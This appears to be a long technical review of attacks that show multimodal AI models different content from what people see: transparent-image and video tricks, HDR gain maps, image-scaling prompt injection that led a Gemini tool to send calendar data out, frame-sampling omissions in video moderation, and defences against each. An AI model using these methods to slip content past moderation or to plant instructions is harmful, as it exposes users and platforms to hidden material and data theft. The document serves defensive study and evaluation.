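The evidence on Bard is harder to interpret. Xia and Chen list Bard and Google's Cloud Vision service as the two exceptions that blended pictures with a solid background instead of deleting the alpha channel. Yet in one of their four main examples, Bard reported a dislocation in an X-ray that a browser displays as a healthy hand. If Bard had blended the file as the browser did, it would have received the image of the healthy hand too.

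Different backgrounds could explain this. Browsers usually use white. Xia and Chen write in one place that both Google services added white, and in another that they added black or white. If Bard used black, it received α · C while the browser showed α · C + (1 − α), so the two could have shown different hands. The test set included 500 pictures made specially for Bard and Gemini, and the X-ray may have been one of them, but Xia and Chen do not say so. Their account of Gemini is also unclear, because they list its programming interface among the systems that deleted the alpha channel but elsewhere describe Gemini as an exception.

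The X-ray is therefore weak evidence that a single attack picture works on nearly every system. It does suggest that adding a background is not enough to protect a model if the viewer's program adds a different one.

An attacker's file also has to look normal in several viewing programs. Windows Photos and Preview on the Mac display transparent images on shades of grey, and Xia and Chen found that the hidden picture showed through on grey unless they kept it to at most a fifth of full brightness. With that limit, none of their 20 test participants noticed anything wrong. When the model deletes the alpha channel, their equations have no solution that hides the picture from a person who sees the file on both white and black, so opening a suspicious file on both backgrounds is a quick way to expose it.

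### α-Cloak and video

Yi, Zhou and colleagues extended the method to video in *Can You Trust What You See?* (October 2025), calling it α-Cloak. Most of the players they examined, including VLC and QuickTime, play video against a black background, so the hidden video has to be the brighter one. They convert both videos to greyscale, squeeze the visible one into the darkest 40 percent of the brightness range and put the hidden one in the rest.

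The viewer therefore sees a dim black-and-white film. It might pass for night footage from a cheap security camera, but it is unlikely to pass for a daytime dashcam clip. Yi and colleagues also list YouTube, Google Drive and OneDrive as having players with grey backgrounds, where the hidden video would start to show, as in the table above. They claim that the method leaves no perceptible traces, but this can be true only for players with a black background, and they report no test with viewers.

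The main experiment used KITTI, a public collection of driving videos in which people have drawn a box around each road user. Yi and colleagues fused ten pairs of videos and ran five object detectors on the results. For each box that a detector drew, they found the human-drawn box that matched it best and divided the area the two boxes shared by the total area they covered. On average, this overlap was 44 percent for the hidden video and 8 percent for the visible one. The study's "100 percent success" means that in all 50 combinations of video and detector, the hidden video was the best match among 21 candidates.

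The ranking is convincing, but the 44 percent is a poor measure of how well the detectors detected objects on the hidden road. The score averages only over the boxes that a detector drew, so an object it missed altogether does not lower the result. Individual detectors averaged from 33 percent for Faster R-CNN to 52 percent for YOLOv5. The study does not report their scores on the original hidden videos, so it is unclear how much the loss of colour and contrast reduced their performance.

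Yi and colleagues ran a larger test on 6,660 fused videos made from clips of human activities. They used Open-VCLIP, a model that ranks written labels by how well they match a video. It ranked the hidden activity first for 71.6 percent of the videos and in the top five for 90.7 percent. The visible activity came first for 0.06 percent, or about four videos. Yi and colleagues write that the hidden label came first in over 90 percent of cases, but that is the top-five figure. The 71.6 percent result still shows that the visible video had almost no influence, but it contradicts the claim of 100 percent success in every experiment. The remaining errors may be ordinary mistakes about grey, low-contrast clips.

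There is much less evidence on Gemini. Yi and colleagues show three answers from Gemini-2.0-Flash, which describe a street with parked cars, a cyclist crossing the scene and a pair of hands knitting. All three match the hidden video. The knitting answer mentions that the picture quality made the stitch hard to identify, but it does not mention a second scene. The study includes Gemini in its 100 percent figure without reporting how many videos the researchers tried, so that figure is not a measured rate for Gemini. The examples do show that at least one way of submitting video to Gemini in 2025 ignored transparency.

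An attacker also needs a video format that can store an alpha channel. Apple's ProRes 4444, HEVC, WebM and animated PNG can, but the study lists MP4, AVI and WMV as formats that cannot. Exporting a clip to one of those normally ends the deception. The attacker must also supply or replace the file. Yi and colleagues imagine someone uploading a clip that goes to both a human administrator and a vehicle's perception software. Live cameras raise separate questions because the attacker does not choose the file.

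### Retests in 2026

Xia and Chen reported the alpha problem to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. In October 2024 their university, the University of Texas at San Antonio, announced that they were working with the three companies to reduce the risk (UTSA, 2024).

Two years later, the companies had dealt with only part of the problem. In November 2026, *A Wolf in Sheep's Pixels* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested AlphaDog on current systems using 100 sexually explicit pictures. A viewer would see the explicit picture, while software that deleted the alpha channel would find a harmless one. Eight of nine multimodal models, including Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, flagged every file. Grok 4.7 flagged none. These all-or-nothing results suggest that the difference lies in file handling, probably because the software around the eight models now composites transparent pictures.

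The dedicated moderation services, which websites use to screen uploads, did far worse. Tencent's service caught all 100 files, but the services from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Alibaba caught none. Three of those five companies had received Xia and Chen's warning.

Google's result also conflicts with the earlier study. Shen and colleagues tested Cloud Vision, one of the two services that Xia and Chen had listed as adding a background. If Cloud Vision still blended pictures with white, it should have processed the explicit version. Either Google has changed the service since then or the earlier classification was wrong.

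An operator therefore cannot apply a good result for Gemini 4 to other products from the same company, and the result may not apply to video either. Shen and colleagues tested still pictures, so their work does not show whether Gemini 4 composites the frames of a transparent video.

### Photographs with a second version for bright screens

The same study found a newer mismatch that every system missed. Many phones and websites now support high dynamic range (HDR) photographs, which show brighter highlights on suitable screens. One common kind of HDR file contains an ordinary picture and a gain map, which specifies how much an HDR screen should brighten or darken each pixel. Older software ignores the map and shows the ordinary picture. The two versions normally show the same scene, but the format does not enforce this, and Shen and colleagues made files whose two versions showed unrelated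 scenes.

Unlike transparency attacks, gain-map attacks work in full colour and in JPEG files. Across 400 test pictures, the HDR version matched the intended scene with an average PSNR of 43 decibels, while the ordinary version was exactly the picture the researchers had chosen. When they hid explicit pictures in the HDR version, all nine models and all six moderation services passed all 100 files, because they processed the harmless ordinary version.

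Shen and colleagues also tested five agents, programs in which a model uses tools to carry out tasks. Each agent had 120 tasks that depended on information in a picture, such as sending a document to an address shown there. The user's HDR screen showed the correct details, while the ordinary version of the picture showed false ones. Four agents acted on the false details every time, and the fifth did so 95 percent of the time.

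Some agents detected the trick when the task was to publish suitable pictures. Claude Code caught it twice, after noticing that the files were unusually large. DeepSeek's agent inspected the files more thoroughly and resisted 82 of 120 attempts. However, it took 7.8 minutes per task, compared with about one minute for the others, and few operators would accept that delay for every picture.

The attack fails if the viewer has an ordinary screen or if a website strips the gain map, because the person then sees the same picture as the model. Shen and colleagues reported the problem to the affected companies. A major social media platform confirmed it, rated it high severity and paid a reward, while the others were still reviewing the reports.

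### Pictures that change when software shrinks them

An ordinary file can also cause a mismatch when it is resized, as most pictures are before they reach a model. A picture made of alternating black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, looks grey from a normal distance. Software that halves its width by keeping every second column will produce solid black or solid white, depending on which columns it keeps. This effect, called aliasing, happens whenever software samples a pattern too sparsely to capture it.

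An image-scaling attack exploits aliasing. Suppose the software shrinks a picture to an eighth of its width and height by keeping one pixel from each block of 64. An attacker who knows which pixels it keeps can draw a second picture using only those. They make up 1.6 percent of the large picture, where they look like scattered specks, but they are all that remains after shrinking.

Better methods combine several neighbouring pixels. Bicubic interpolation, for example, uses 16 and weights some more heavily than others. If the software does not blur the picture first, the other 48 pixels in each block still have no effect on the result, so the attacker can concentrate on the few with the most weight.

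Researchers first used image-scaling attacks against image classifiers that required pictures of a fixed size. In August 2025 the security company Trail of Bits applied them to multimodal products. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* describes successful attacks on Gemini's website, programming interface and command-line tool, as well as Google's Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone and Genspark, an AI agent from another company.

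The hidden content was text. In the command-line demonstration, Gemini acted on it and sent data from the user's calendar to an outside address. The failure of perception came earlier, when the user approved a harmless picture with no way of knowing that the model would receive a different one. The command-line tool showed no preview, and Vertex AI Studio showed the full-size picture rather than the smaller version sent to the model.

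Trail of Bits reports demonstrations but no success rates. The attack also takes more preparation than AlphaDog. Software libraries shrink pictures in slightly different ways, so the researchers first had to work out which method each product used. The reduction also has to be large, because otherwise the hidden picture may become visible at full size, as Xia and Chen point out.

Google's reply is known only second-hand. According to a market-news summary by AllMind AI, Google acknowledged the research but said the risk arises only when a user has switched off safeguards. The calendar theft did depend on a setting that let tools run without confirmation, but Trail of Bits says this setting was part of the default configuration of Zapier, the connector it used. Requiring confirmation would stop the theft, but the model would still receive a picture the user had not seen.

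The success rate of scaling attacks on Gemini is uncertain. *Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025) reports a success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash of 84.5 percent in its summary but 87 and 91 percent in its results, and the tests used only 20 pictures. The paper calls the changes imperceptible because a measure of distance was low, but the average distances correspond to a PSNR of about 21 to 23 decibels, a much larger change than in VISTA's pictures, which averaged 30 decibels. It also gives no results for the same pictures without shrinking, so the changes may have confused the model even without it.

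*Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, November 2026) reports a more careful experiment, using 300 generated scenes full of fine texture, such as foliage and woven fabric, with words worked into the larger shapes. An attack succeeded if a model did not report the words at 512 by 512 pixels but did report them in a smaller copy. The average success rate across GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini-3-Flash fell as the copy got larger, from 59 percent at 64 by 64 pixels to 18 percent at 128 by 128, 7 percent at 224 by 224 and 6 percent at 336 by 336.

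Zhao and colleagues themselves shrank the pictures and describe the smallest size as a stress test, so the 59 percent figure does not measure the rate for any product in normal use. It also does not show that people overlook the words, because only the models had to miss them at full size.

These pictures work differently from those of Trail of Bits. Shrinking averages away the fine texture that masks the words, much as stepping back from the screen would. The usual remedies for aliasing therefore do nothing. Zhao and colleagues tried blurring, careful resampling, compression and other standard filters, and the success rate stayed between 67 and 69 percent, compared with 68 percent without any filter. (These figures come from a separate test with a more lenient rule for success.)

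None of these scaling studies used video. But frames from a high-resolution camera shrink a lot when a model takes in many at once, which would help an attacker who could replace the file.

### Giving the person and the model the same picture

The person and the model see different pictures because two programs decode the same file independently, and the effective fixes prevent that independent decoding. Training a better model would not help, because a model that reads 75 on a sign is correctly reading the picture it received.

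For transparent video, Yi and colleagues recommend blending every frame with a black background before the model receives it. The model then gets P instead of C, provided that the viewer's player also uses black. If the backgrounds differ, the person and the model still see different values, and the difference is

(1 − α) · (B_viewer − B_model).

The difference disappears only if the pixel is fully opaque or the two backgrounds are the same. For the pixel from the start of this section, a model that composites on black gets 0.2, while a person viewing it in a browser sees 0.95. Xia and Chen worked out how to make attack images for this combination.

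It is safer to composite the file once, when it arrives, and save the result without an alpha channel. The person and the model then both use that copy, which has no transparent areas for a later program to fill with its own background.

Alternatively, the operator can refuse transparent files. If α is 1 everywhere, the compositing formula reduces to P = C on any background, so there is no second picture. Ordinary camera footage doesn't need transparency, so a system that accepts only such footage can reject any frame with an alpha value below 1. Yi and colleagues similarly suggest flagging transparency where nobody would expect it.

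Services that have to accept logos and graphics need a more selective check. Xia and Chen's detector composites a picture on 256 shades of grey background and compares each result's brightness range with the stored picture's. In an attack picture the two ranges hardly overlap, because one version has to be darker than the other. The detector separated 1,000 ordinary pictures from 1,000 attack pictures without error, but those attacks replaced whole pictures. If an attacker changed only a small road sign, most of the two versions would be identical, so their brightness ranges would probably overlap enough for the file to pass.

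Removing the gain map from an HDR photograph on arrival has the same effect as removing transparency. To keep HDR, a service can instead decode both versions and compare their shapes and colours, ignoring differences in brightness. Shen and colleagues' version of this check caught all 600 attack files in their test and wrongly flagged one of 134 real photographs from eight phone models. When they altered individual characters in ways that took the check into account, one of 100 attempts got past it.

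Scaling is harder to deal with. Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking pictures, so that every pixel the person sees also reaches the model. It advises against looking for a safer shrinking method, because attackers can also target less common ones. Limiting uploads is practical for single pictures, but long videos need small frames to fit within a language model's limits.

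Zhao and colleagues propose a check called ScaleGuard, which reads a picture at full size and in nine smaller versions, and rejects it if text appears repeatedly in the smaller versions but not at full size. It cut the attacks' success rate from 61 to 24 percent. Against attackers who had adapted to it, the rate fell from 43 to 15 percent. It rejected none of the 110 clean pictures in the two tests. But it takes ten readings per picture, which would require a lot of computation at one frame per second, and it checks only for text, so it would miss a car or an empty road that appears only in the smaller versions.

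Trail of Bits says that if software has to shrink or convert a picture, the user should always see the version the model receives. Black Hat Europe's *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), the summary of a later talk on the same work, also recommends this and names dithering among the other processing steps that attackers could exploit. The preview therefore has to show the picture after all processing, just before it enters the vision encoder. The operator should save the preview as an ordinary opaque picture, because the viewing program might otherwise alter it again.

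Such a preview exposes every attack in this section, because a viewer can see the false speed limit or the hidden text. It would not expose a perturbation, which looks harmless in the model's copy too. For monitoring, the operator could store the frames the model received with its answer.

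## What video models leave out

Even when a file decodes the same way everywhere, a model may process only a small part of it. Researchers at the University of Washington exploited this in 2017 against Google's Cloud Video Intelligence service. The service was a classifier rather than a multimodal model, and it returned labels for a video's contents, each with a confidence score.

Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017), in *Deceiving Google's Cloud Video Intelligence API Built for Summarizing Videos*, inserted an unrelated picture into Google's own sample videos once every two seconds, or one frame in 50 at 25 frames per second. The top label for a film about animals became "Audi", with 98 percent confidence, when the picture was a car, and "Pasta", with 99 percent, when it was a plate of food. In all twelve combinations of three videos and four pictures, the top label described the inserted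 picture, and the service returned no labels for the original film. The researchers call the change hardly noticeable, but they report no test with viewers.

In a follow-up paper, *Attacking Automatic Video Analysis Algorithms* (2017), Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues worked out which frames the service was analyzing. They made a one-minute video that showed the same building in every frame. When they replaced the first frame of each second with a car, every label concerned cars. When they replaced any other single frame in each second, the labels still described a building. The service was evidently analyzing only the first of the 25 frames in each second.

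Sampling doesn't fully explain the earlier result. With one picture inserted every two seconds, half of the frames the service sampled still showed the original film, yet the labels left the film out. The service's way of combining frames must have favoured the inserted picture, perhaps because it stayed the same while the film kept changing. Blending the picture into a frame at a quarter of full strength, once per second, also worked. Ordinary adversarial examples did not fool the service.

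An attacker can use the same gap to hide a video by keeping the frames that the software reads harmless and putting anything in the frames between them. Hosseini and colleagues warned that illegal videos could pass a filter this way, and they proposed sampling frames at random moments. To simulate this, they put the foreign picture into two randomly chosen frames of each second, and the labels stayed mostly the same as for the original video. Random sampling prevents an attacker from knowing which frames to change, but the software still skips most of the video.

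### Three losses between video and answer

Cao and colleagues studied content that viewers can plainly see but a multimodal model doesn't report. Unlike an α-Cloak file, their videos contain no second picture, and the attacker doesn't compute a perturbation. The researchers trace the omissions to three losses.

Video models can miss visual details for three reasons. First, they sample only some of the frames. Second, they merge visual tokens, which affects small objects most. If a model averages each two-by-two block of tokens, an object that fills only one of the four contributes a quarter of the result and the background contributes the rest. Third, the language model makes weak use of the visual tokens.

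To test for the third loss, the researchers compared LLaVA-Video-7B, an open multimodal model, with its own vision encoder on 100 harmless and 100 harmful videos per category. Both did well on the harmless videos, but the full model did much worse than the encoder alone on the harmful ones. The encoder had therefore picked up evidence that was missing from the full model's answers. The language model didn't necessarily ignore that evidence, because some of it may have been lost when LLaVA-Video merged tokens between the encoder and the language model.

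### The omission experiment

For the main experiment, the researchers took 200 ordinary videos and added violence, crime or pornography in three ways. They replaced four seconds at a random point with a harmful clip, placed a small harmful video in the bottom right corner throughout, or laid a half-transparent harmful video over every frame. They then asked five open models whether each video contained the type of content they had added. The omission rate is the share of videos for which the model said no. These are the average rates across the five models.

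| What the researchers added | Violence | Crime | Pornography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-second clip | 99% | 91% | 100% |
| Corner picture | 98% | 87% | 76% |
| Transparent overlay | 93% | 82% | 93% |

The averages hide large differences between models. LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B missed pornography in the corner in 41 percent of videos, while VideoLLaMA2 and ShareGPT4Video missed it in all of them.

The corner picture had a fifth of the frame's width and height, or 4 percent of its area. LLaVA-Video-7B's omission rate fell below 20 percent in all three categories only when the researchers enlarged the picture to half the frame's width and height, or a quarter of its area. Making the overlay more opaque helped even less. For three of the five models, the omission rate barely changed between 30 and 70 percent opacity, although at 70 percent the harmful video is more visible than the video beneath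 it.

A model that still answers no at that point may be bad at recognising violence or crime, or biased towards answering no. Showing it the harmful video alone would test this. The study comes close to this only for LLaVA-Video-7B, by enlarging the corner picture until it filled the frame. The model then reported pornography every time, but its omission rate for crime still fluctuated at the largest sizes. For the other four models, some of the omissions in the table may have happened even if the harmful video had been shown alone.

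A model could also correctly report that a video contained harmful content but describe that content wrongly. The researchers asked for the time, position and nature of the harmful content in videos where a model had detected it, and they published nine of the answers. All nine gave the wrong time, and several gave a time after the end of the video. In one video of less than two minutes, a theft took place between 0:51 and 0:54, but the model put it at 59:00 and described a woman with long blonde hair in a hospital. The model did correctly report that the corner pictures were in a corner. Nine selected examples can't establish an error rate, but they show that an answer can count as a success under the omission rate even when the model describes the wrong scene.

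### How much sampling can explain

Sampling alone cannot produce omission rates near 100 percent for the four-second clips. If sampled frames are g seconds apart and an event of d seconds starts at a random moment, the chance that it misses every sampled frame is

1 − d/g, when d is shorter than g.

An event that lasts at least as long as the gap between sampled frames always appears in at least one frame. With 16 evenly spaced frames from a two-minute video, the gap is 8 seconds, so the model misses a four-second clip half the time. In a one-minute video the gap is four seconds, so the clip always appears. The longest video among the nine published examples lasts 2 minutes 39 seconds, and 16 frames from it would miss the clip 62 percent of the time. Three of the five models can run on eight frames or fewer. Using eight frames instead of 16 for a two-minute video raises the chance of missing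 the clip from 50 to 77 percent.

The measured omission rate for inserted clips was about 97 percent. If sampling missed half of the clips, the models must have failed to report the harmful content in about 93 percent of the videos where they received a harmful frame. The result for pornography is especially hard to explain by sampling, because all five models had omission rates of 100 percent even though one frame is usually enough to recognise pornography.

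Results from two of the models are stronger evidence for this. ShareGPT4Video selects key frames instead of spacing them evenly, and it still missed 98 percent of the clips. LLaVA-Video-7B missed 95 percent. Cao and colleagues list LLaVA-Video as taking one frame per second, and if they ran it that way, it received about four frames of any four-second clip.

One reason, according to the same group's follow-up, *Poisoning Prompt-Guided Sampling in Video Large Language Models* (2025), is that detection depends on the proportion of harmful frames rather than their number. One violent frame among 16 is only 6 percent of the model's input, and the other 15 suggest an ordinary video. Sampling more densely adds harmful and harmless frames in the same proportion.

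Models are also more likely to miss an event entirely in a longer video. Cao and colleagues say that models typically take 32 frames from an hour of video, which puts the frames almost two minutes apart. An event lasting a minute would fall between frames about half the time. Under the formula, once the gaps are longer than the event, doubling the length of the video halves the chance of catching it. The risk therefore grows more slowly than the exponential rate that Cao and colleagues describe.

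### How much token merging can explain

In September 2026, Zhu, Song and colleagues tested the effect of merging by switching it off or reducing it in five open models (*Do Input-Level Defenses Transfer to Observation-Level Attacks on VideoLLMs?*). They used corner pictures and overlays, which appear in every frame, so sampling could not have caused the omissions. The models had previously detected none of the harmful content in these videos. With merging on, and after a filter had cleaned the frames, they detected 4.8 percent of it. With merging off, they detected 11 percent.

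The researchers attribute the loss of evidence to merging, but their figures support a weaker conclusion, since 89 percent of the harmful content remained undetected without it. The effect also varied widely. Without merging, VideoLLaMA3 detected 28 percentage points more pornography but 4 points less violence, and LLaVA-Video-7B hardly improved. The models may also have performed poorly with more tokens than they normally receive, in which case the test understates the damage from merging.

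Zhu and colleagues suggest that pornography is easier to detect because a single frame can reveal it, whereas violence and crime often depend on how an action unfolds. Merging affects detail within a frame but not the number of frames, which would explain why switching it off helped mostly with pornography. But their suggestion doesn't fit the earlier study's results for inserted clips, where pornography was the only category that no model ever reported.

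The researchers tried eleven filters, most of them designed to remove perturbations from still pictures. On average, the filters recovered 4.9 percent of omissions when the attacker had tried to keep harmful frames out of the sample, and 3 percent when the harmful content was in every frame. A filter cannot restore a frame that the software never sampled, and the corner pictures and overlays contain no perturbation to remove.

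### Gemini's current sampling rate

The five models that Cao and colleagues tested all date from 2024 and were small enough to run on two consumer graphics cards. The researchers asked one yes-or-no question about each video, although they were concerned about people who rely on summaries. A summary would probably omit more, because the request wouldn't prompt the model to look for violence. They tested no closed models. They say that Gemini 1.5 Pro takes 16 frames per video, citing a 2023 report on the first Gemini models, but Google now lists one frame per second as the default for all Gemini models.

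That rate changes the arithmetic considerably. This table gives the chance that an event at a random moment misses every sampled frame.

| Length of event | One frame every 8 seconds | One frame per second | Five frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 second | 88% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 seconds | 94% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.1 seconds | 99% | 90% | 50% |

Gemini samples one frame per second by default, so the four-second clip always appears in about four frames, and only events shorter than a second can fall between samples. Gemini also processes the soundtrack, which may reveal a crash or a shout that no frame shows. But in a two-minute video, those four frames are only 3 percent of the 120 sampled. If a clip's share of the frames matters as much in Gemini as in the open models, Gemini could still fail to report the clip.

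The table also covers only a single continuous event. The 2017 attack spread the inserted material over the whole video, and an attacker who knows which frame the software reads each second could in principle insert material into all the others. Google's guide doesn't specify which frame Gemini reads, and none of these studies tested the attack on a Gemini model.

Small objects remain a problem at any frame rate. Gemini uses 70 tokens per video frame by default. If those tokens cover the frame evenly, a corner picture of the size used in the experiment would get about three. It would get 11 at the high setting, and 45 if the frame were a still photograph.

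The risk grows if a developer lowers the frame rate to save money. Google's own example uses one frame every two seconds, so a one-second event falls between frames half the time. For its newer Flash models, Google generally recommends agentic processing, which Doshi and Lučić (2026) present in *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini* as a way to find split-second changes that are "easily missed at 1 FPS". But the model must first use the frames, sound or transcript to select which stretches to examine more closely, and it may pass over a brief, silent event. Google still recommends the fixed rate when a task needs precision across the whole clip.

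### Later tests on closed models

The two follow-ups to the omission study also used only open models. The best evidence on closed models comes from *Moment-Video* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which tests ordinary brief events rather than planted ones. It contains 1,000 questions whose answers depend on a short moment, such as an object falling or a ball changing direction. In a sample of 300 questions, 88 percent of these events lasted no more than a second.

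People answered 84 percent of the questions correctly. At one frame per second, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 27 percent and GPT-5.4 scored 20 percent. The best model, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Pro, scored 40 percent with its default settings. The true gap between people and models is probably somewhat smaller, because a model got credit for a multiple-choice question only if it answered correctly with the options in several orders. People can't have faced the same requirement, since their score comes from 300 answers to 200 questions.

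Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 27 to 38 percent when sampling increased to five frames per second, but was 36 percent at eight and 37 percent at sixteen. Since few events could have fallen between sampled frames at the higher rates, most of the remaining errors must have another cause. Liu and colleagues checked this for open models. Two reviewers judged that frames sampled at eight per second contained enough evidence to answer between 278 and 291 of 300 questions, depending on the model. The models answered only 21 to 32 percent of those correctly.

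Some of the correct answers were probably guesses. When the researchers removed the frames that showed the decisive event, the accuracy of one open model, Qwen3.6-27B, fell from 31 to 16 percent. About half of its score therefore didn't require seeing the event.

Long videos were hardest. At eight frames per second, Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 41 percent of questions about videos of five to ten seconds but only 5 percent about videos longer than three minutes, although the test included few videos that long. The Gemini models in this test don't support agentic processing, so the results may not apply to models that do.

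A newer model also had trouble keeping track of simple events. *The Low Frequency Trap* (2026) tested how accurately Gemini 3.6 Flash reported the events in synthetic videos at about one frame per second. Gemini's F1 score, which falls when a model misses or invents events, was 36 percent. The best open model scored 16 percent, and it invented events far more often.

Models may also fill in what they have not seen. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) removed a segment from each of 100 first-person videos and asked models for a summary. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept to the visible actions in 38 percent of its summaries, and GPT-5-nano in 32 percent. The rest included actions from the missing segment, according to the language model that graded them. If a model does the same with the gaps between sampled frames, its report will read as a continuous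 account and won't show which parts of the video were never sampled.

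## Whether people really fail to notice

Most papers on perturbations call their changes imperceptible because a numerical measure of the change is small. Zhang and colleagues use the word without having tested whether people notice the changes. For their two main examples, they don't print the altered picture and clip, but note that no pixel value changed by more than 1.6 percent of the full range in one and 0.39 percent in the other. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) examined 27 papers that relied on limits of this kind. Half used them because other papers did, a fifth assumed without evidence that they match human perception, and the rest gave no justification.

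### What a budget looks like

If every pixel value changes by the maximum, the PSNR is 20 · log₁₀(255/ε), with ε in steps.

| Budget | Share of the full range | PSNR | Two neighbouring pixels on a grey wall of brightness 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.4% | 48 dB | 127 and 129 |
| 4/255 | 1.6% | 36 dB | 124 and 132 |
| 8/255 | 3.1% | 30 dB | 120 and 136 |
| 16/255 | 6.3% | 24 dB | 112 and 144 |
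| 32/255 | 12.5% | 18 dB | 96 and 160 |

Each doubling of the budget costs six decibels. Real perturbations usually score higher because many pixel values stay short of the limit.

A change stands out more against open sky than in foliage, and neither number reflects this. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that small changes can also look larger in dark areas. On a standard screen, raising a pixel's value by 16 steps more than triples the light it gives off if it starts at 10, but adds about a fifth if it starts at 200, so the same change would be much easier to see in night footage.

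Display size also affects whether people notice a perturbation. When a control room shows a camera's video in a small tile, the software may average each block of four by four pixels into one. If the changes to those 16 pixels were independent, averaging would divide their typical size by four, so a perturbation of 16 steps would look like one of 4. Averaging reduces perturbations from M-Attack less, because they contain recognisable shapes and neighbouring pixels therefore tend to change in the same direction.

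Altering only some frames of a video can make it flicker, which a frame-by-frame PSNR does not measure. Zhang and colleagues altered only the sampled frames, so each of their five-second clips has 10 altered frames among 150, each on screen for a thirtieth of a second. A viewer might see a faint flash twice a second, especially if the camera and the scene are still. Averaging the error over the whole clip, including the 140 untouched frames, would raise the PSNR by about 12 decibels without making the flashes any fainter. At 1/255 the flashes are probably too weak to see, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this at any budget.

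People also tolerate some large changes better than others. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019), participants chose between original and altered pictures, so choosing the altered ones 50 percent of the time would mean that the changes didn't put them off. They chose pictures with ordinary adversarial noise 49.7 percent of the time when the noise was at its usual small size, and 33.2 percent when the researchers let it grow to about a third of the full range. They chose pictures with large but smooth changes 43.7 percent of the time. This shows that people didn't much mind the smooth changes, but not that they failed to see them.

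### Tests with viewers

A few studies have asked people directly whether they can tell that a picture was altered. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) presents a successor to M-Attack and tests it with viewers, who labelled 25 altered and 25 untouched pictures. They flagged 42 percent of the altered ones at 16/255 and 27.4 percent at 8/255.

The 42 percent means little without the share of untouched pictures that people flagged by mistake. Psychologists combine the two as

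d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of altered pictures flagged, F is the share of untouched pictures flagged, and z converts a share into standard deviations. If viewers flagged 10 percent of the untouched pictures, d′ would be about 1.1, a modest ability to tell them apart. If they flagged 42 percent of those as well, it would be zero, and they would be guessing. At 8/255 the participants flagged fewer altered pictures and made more mistakes on untouched ones, so they had clearly moved towards guessing.

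The same researchers compared four attacks at a budget of 16/255. They showed participants 40 pictures, all of them altered, but said that only half were and asked participants to choose those 20. Participants chose pictures from AnyAttack 84 percent of the time and those from M-Attack about 30 percent of the time. These percentages are not detection rates, because the average had to be 50 percent whatever participants could see. The ranking still shows that attacks with the same budget can differ greatly in how visible they are.

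At 4/255, people do seem nearly unable to see the alteration. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) showed 26 volunteers pairs of face photographs, with the original beside an altered version. They could choose either picture or answer that the two were the same. The paper reports chance-level performance at 4/255, but chance is an odd standard here, because anyone who saw no difference and answered honestly would say "the same" and be marked wrong. By contrast, *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) used a picture altered at 8/255, a level many attack papers treat as invisible, to show its participants what a highly perturbed image looks like.

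Attackers may also need to make larger changes when the target is harder to fool. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) argues that attacks produce visible artefacts when they have to work reliably against robust networks. Even a defence that fails to stop an attack could therefore make it easier to see.

The evidence on transparent files is weaker. Xia and Chen recruited 20 people aged 18 to 45 on and around a university campus and showed them AlphaDog pictures. All of them named the picture the attacker wanted them to see, and none reported anything odd. But Xia and Chen don't say how many pictures each person saw, for how long or on what screen, and they mention no ordinary pictures for comparison. Naming what a picture shows is also easier than checking it for tampering. And with only 20 participants, there would be about a 5 percent chance that none of them noticed anything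 even if 14 percent of the population would.

For image viewers with grey backgrounds, Xia and Chen also report that the mean squared error between the intended and displayed pictures stayed below 0.08, which they take as confirmation that the attack is stealthy. An error of 0.08 corresponds to a PSNR of 11 decibels, far worse than the 24 decibels of a perturbation at 16/255. Much of that error may come from a general darkening that nobody would question, but the mean squared error can't distinguish darkening from a faint outline of the hidden picture.

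Yi and colleagues report no viewer test for α-Cloak. They chose the brightness ranges of the two videos by experimenting with 6,680 fused videos, but do not explain who judged the results or how.

### Perturbations that influence people

Perturbations computed for machines also affect people slightly. Elsayed and colleagues showed 38 people pictures for 63 to 71 milliseconds, then covered each one with flashing random patterns and asked which of two things it showed, such as a cat or a dog. They had computed the perturbations on ten image classifiers, each fitted with a filter that imitated the eye's loss of sharpness away from the centre of gaze. They capped the perturbations at 32/255 so that people would notice the noise but could still recognise the animal if they had time.

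People made more mistakes when a picture of a cat had a perturbation towards "dog" added to it than when the same perturbation was added upside down. The upside-down version has the same amount and kind of noise, but it changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5 percent of pictures. A later analysis estimated the difference in people's error rates at 4 to 9 percentage points.

In another condition, neither answer was right. For example, participants might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between cat and dog. They chose the option the image had been altered towards more than half the time, so the perturbation had done more than make the picture hard to see. The effect was statistically reliable only for the faster answers.

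Brief viewing and heavy noise make it uncertain what this means for ordinary looking. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report a follow-up with unlimited viewing time in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. The 50 participants made errors on 13.5 percent of the altered cats and dogs and 8.9 percent of the upside-down controls. The researchers acknowledge that the noise may have covered some telling details.

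Their main experiments therefore used budgets from 2/255 to 16/255 and let people look for as long as they liked. In the most convincing one, 389 people saw two versions of the same picture, for example an omelette, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". They chose the version that looked more like a cat in some questions and more like a truck in others. Their answers changed with the question, so they can't just have been choosing the noisier or sharper version.

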